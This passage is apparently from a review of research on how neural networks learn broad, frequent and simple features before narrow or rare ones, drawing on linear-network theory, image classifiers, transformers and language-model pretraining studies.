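| 2.4 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 3.6 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

At time 3.6, the network has learned that a salmon is an animal but hardly distinguishes it from a canary, so it partly attributes the ability to fly to both. Saxe and colleagues compare this kind of error to young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

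### Why broad distinctions usually come first

In nested categories like these, the squared singular value of a distinction is a sum over its own level and each level below it. The term for each level is the number of items that share a property times the number of such properties per category. For animal against plant, the sum is $2\times1+1\times1=3$. Broader distinctions have larger singular values because more items share their properties and because their sums include the terms from the levels below.

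Adding narrow properties therefore shrinks the gap without reversing the order. If each item had ten properties of its own instead of one, the singular values would be 3.5 for animal against plant and 3.2 for canary against salmon, so the network would learn the two distinctions at almost the same time.

Frequency has a weaker effect in the linear network than in the signal-noise model. Suppose there are 20 cat breeds and 20 dog breeds, and each breed has one property that it shares with its superclass and one of its own. The singular value is $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ for cat against dog and 1 for the breeds, so the network takes about four times as long to learn the breeds. In the solved example with coarse labels, fur took hundreds of millions of times longer than ears. The linear network must output each breed's own property, so its task resembles training on breed labels. The singular value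 also grows only with the square root of the number of items that share a property, because each item has its own input. In the signal-noise model, all cats share an input direction, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of cats.

Saxe and colleagues prove that finer distinctions always have smaller singular values when properties spread down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch. If every category splits into ten and each level contributes equally to the similarity between items, each level takes about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as long to learn as the one above it.

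The order can reverse when members of the same category have opposite values on some properties. Suppose we add two such properties per kingdom, for example one that is $+1$ for feathers and $-1$ for scales. These properties cancel out when animals are compared with plants, so the singular value for that distinction stays at $\sqrt3$. The singular value for canary against salmon rises to $\sqrt5$, so the network learns to tell them apart first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this kind of structure explains why people sometimes learn a middle-level category, such as "bird", before "animal".

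Noise can prevent the network from learning a small category at all. Suppose a dataset has $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties, and a category consists of $K_o$ items that tend to have the same $K_f$ properties. Saxe and colleagues show that, when the dataset is large, the network recovers the category only if

$$\mathrm{SNR}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1,$$

where SNR measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26. With only 20 items it scores 0.63, and the network misses it. With 20 items and 80 properties the score is again 1.26, so additional shared properties can make up for rarity.

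Saxe and colleagues reproduce an earlier simulation in which the same order appears in a deep nonlinear network trained on the properties of animals and plants. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The data was also a small artificial hierarchy, so the simulation doesn't show whether the order holds for photographs or text.

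### Image classifiers start with simple patterns

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. They used plain stochastic gradient descent to train networks on four two-class tasks: two with CIFAR-10 photographs, one with handwritten digits, and one with artificial inputs.

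For each task, they found the step at which the network first did as well as a linear classifier. At that step, they measured how much the network's answer reveals about the correct label, and how much it still reveals once the linear classifier's answer is known. The difference is the part the linear classifier explains. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with a classifier that was equally accurate but made its errors at random.

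| Task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| First or last five CIFAR-10 classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial inputs | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The evidence is weakest for the digits, because two classifiers that are both right 87% of the time will often agree by chance. For the third task, Nakkiran and colleagues chose the linear classifier that best matched the network's answers, which makes agreement easier to find. As training continued, the amount the linear classifier explained stayed roughly constant while the network's accuracy kept rising, so the network kept what it had learned first and added to it.

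They found a similar sequence when they replaced the linear classifier with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. These networks explained shares of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of an 18-layer ResNet's early success, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for equally accurate random classifiers.

The task with artificial inputs separates simplicity from frequency. Its label is the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle+\sin\langle w',x\rangle$, where $w$ and $w'$ are fixed perpendicular directions. Every input contains both parts, so rarity can't explain why the network learned the linear part first. The photographs don't separate the two, because a linear classifier can use patterns such as overall color, which are both simple and present in nearly every image.

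Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied what a network uses in its training data at each stage of training. They made three artificial copies of CIFAR-10. The crudest contained random images that matched each class's average and covariance (how pixels vary together). The other two came from image generators and looked increasingly realistic. The researchers trained ResNet-18 from the same starting weights on each copy and on the original, and tested every network on real photographs.

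The network trained on random images matched the one trained on photographs for about 50 steps, and those trained on the more realistic copies matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. One pass through the data takes about 390 steps, so the averages and covariances account for only the first eighth of a pass, and the best copy accounts for about five of the 200 passes. Refinetti and colleagues found similar sequences in four other architectures, including a vision transformer, and in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

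This kind of order can appear without the function becoming more complex. Refinetti and colleagues also trained a single neuron, whose decision boundary is always a straight line. The line first depended only on the class averages, then on the covariances, and then on finer details of the data.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity, because common features change class averages more. A feature in 98% of cat photographs shifts the average cat image by nearly its full strength, while one in 2% shifts it by a fiftieth of its strength. A network that starts by learning class averages will therefore learn common features first.

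### Broad and narrow classes in photographs

In a test that bears directly on subclasses, Refinetti and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two broad classes, one with cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses, and the other with birds and vehicles. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the photographs and on two sets of random images. Each broad class had a single average and covariance in the first set, while each of the ten original classes had its own in the second.

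Both sets matched the photographs for the same number of steps. At that point, the network seems to have moved on to finer details that both sets lacked. If it had begun to use differences between the ten classes instead, the more detailed set should have matched for longer. The more detailed set gave better accuracy later in training. This is consistent with the network learning broad classes first, but the test covers only the differences that averages and covariances can express.

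Other evidence on broad and narrow classes is less direct. Refinetti and colleagues cite Doimo and others (2020), who found that broad classes separate in earlier layers than narrow ones in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. That analysis compares layers rather than stages of training. The transfer experiments on ImageNet and iNaturalist measured only final accuracy. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they saw the opposite order, with narrow classes first, but the classes in each pair had little in common.

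### Transformers add directions gradually

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues prove a result for transformers that resembles the linear-network solution. They simplify the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, by allowing only diagonal weight matrices. If the weights start at a small scale $\alpha$, training proceeds in stages that each last a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$. The loss is nearly flat for most of each stage, and at most one new entry of the weight products becomes large at the end.

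The first entry to grow is the one with the largest gradient $g$ at the start, and this takes about $\log(1/\alpha)/|g|$. The learning time of a mode in the linear network has the same form. Here, though, the gradients change after every stage, so what the network has already learned affects what it learns next. An entry cannot grow while its gradient is zero. Similarly, once the network has fitted the photographs by their common feature, fine-grained features under coarse labels have gradients close to zero and grow very slowly.

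Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained ordinary vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam. They tracked the stable rank of the change in the attention weights. Stable rank roughly counts the directions that have changed substantially. For example, it is 1.01 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1, and 2 for one with singular values 1 and 1. The stable rank rose gradually during training, even though the theorem covers neither Adam nor cross-entropy loss. The gradual rise was clearer when the weights started smaller, and weaker on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

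Rank measures how many directions the network has learned, but not which features they represent. The experiments therefore support gradual learning but do not test whether common or simple features come first.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a theory in which frequency and simplicity act together. When weights start very small, they argue, each layer mainly strengthens the directions with the largest values in the matrix

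$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,z_iz_i^\top,$$

where $z_i$ is the output of the previous layer and $y_i$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose a feature of strength $s$ appears in a fraction $\rho$ of the positive examples and in none of the negative ones. If the classes are equally large, its value in this matrix is $\tfrac12\rho s^2$, which is the frequency and strength factor from the growth law. The network can learn the direction only if this value exceeds the random fluctuations in a finite dataset. The theory also favors features that are simple functions of the previous layer's output, and a deeper layer can find features simple that an earlier layer could not.

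Dandi and colleagues turned the theory into a procedure that selects these directions layer by layer, without gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, the procedure was more accurate than layer-by-layer training with gradient descent when data and training steps were limited. This supports the theory as a description of early training but doesn't separate the two influences.

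### Rare words and long contexts

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 language models with up to 6 billion parameters. For their main analysis, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed test set throughout training. For most tokens, the loss stayed high, fell over a fairly short period, then levelled off. They took the middle of the fall as the token's learning time.

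On average, the model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. It also learned tokens it could predict from a short context before those that required a long one. It learned books, papers and general web text first and code last. The total loss still fell smoothly, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues.

These measurements don't separate frequency from difficulty, because rare tokens may also be harder to predict and code differs from ordinary prose in many ways. Wang and colleagues controlled difficulty by training a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of one to ten steps, with every length equally common. The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, so the order does not require some kinds of example to be more common than others.

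The test still doesn't make all skills equally frequent. Long expressions contain the same operations as short ones, so examples of every length may train the model to do a single operation, while only a tenth of them require ten steps. Simple skills are often common for this reason, which makes the effects of simplicity and frequency hard to separate even in artificial data.

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to change the training data. They gave more weight to text whose tokens the model tends to learn in a chosen period and less to other text. The validation loss then fell 11% faster.

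### Changing only the frequency

Two experiments test the effect of frequency more directly by changing how often something appears in the training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. In the text they used, the name China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million.

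At each stage of training, they fitted a simple formula that predicted the model's choice from three things: which name had appeared more often so far, which name came first in the question, and which country was larger. To find out how much the model relied on each, they removed it from the formula and measured how much worse the predictions became.

Early in training, the models tended to choose the more frequent name. What happened next depended on how much of the training data consisted of worked examples of the comparison:

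| Share of worked examples | What the model relied on, in order |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position in the question |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct answer from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then the correct answer within the first 1,000 steps |

In all four conditions, the reliance on frequency peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. When Chan and colleagues then selected text so that every country appeared about equally often, this reliance became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when the worked examples also mentioned countries equally often, and in that case the models learned the correct comparison earliest.

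This is good evidence that frequency causes the early preference. However, the models first learn a rule of thumb that favors common names. It works fairly well because larger countries tend to appear more often, so it resembles the shortcuts in the previous section. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name.

Chan and colleagues found the same three phases in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained without artificial examples. Some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes.

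Huang and colleagues, who found that only larger models learn rare tasks, ran a cleaner test of learning a skill. They inserted examples of an artificial task that was unlikely to occur in ordinary text, and chose realistic frequencies by comparing it with two similar tasks that do occur there, comparison and addition. The same task appeared at different frequencies in different training runs, so its difficulty stayed fixed. Models developed more features related to the task when they were wider or trained on more frequent examples.

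### Frequent and rare facts

Studies of facts mostly compare frequencies that occur naturally. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows OLMo, an earlier family of open language models, through training and estimates how often each fact appears in the data. Frequent facts were more likely to be recalled correctly at early checkpoints, and the link between frequency and recall grew stronger later. Rare facts did not catch up in the period covered. If they were only learned later, they should eventually catch up, and the link should weaken.

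Frequency also affects how a model represents a fact. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as country and capital. In some models, a single linear function turns the representation of France into that of Paris, and does the same for other countries and their capitals. They found that such functions are linked to how often the terms appear in the training data, throughout pretraining. They could also estimate a term's frequency from the quality of the linear function, even for a model with different training data.

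Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared models of several sizes and architectures trained on the same data. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed noticeably on rare ones. This agrees with the results on model size by Huang and colleagues, though it doesn't show when each model learned a fact.

None of these three studies can separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity. A fact that appears often probably also appears in more wordings and alongside more related facts, which could make it easier to learn.

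*LMEnt* (2025) reports a more complicated pattern. The project tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each fact appeared between tests. Overall, the model recalled frequent facts better. But among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval, it forgot more than it learned, for a net loss of 5.2%, while facts that appeared one to ten times had a net gain of 8%. The model also learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps.

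Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a model that has already learned most of the frequent facts can forget many of them but has few left to learn. The forgetting is still a problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which alignment with a feature never falls while its examples keep appearing. That version leaves out the interference between tasks that Huang and colleagues describe.

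### Settings that change the order

Some training settings weaken or reverse the order, which otherwise looks stable. In the linear network, removing a layer makes all modes reach half strength at the same time. Saxe and colleagues derived their learning times for small starting weights, and they note that training can behave very differently if the network starts with substantial knowledge. Spectral gradient descent and a large initial step size can reverse the order.
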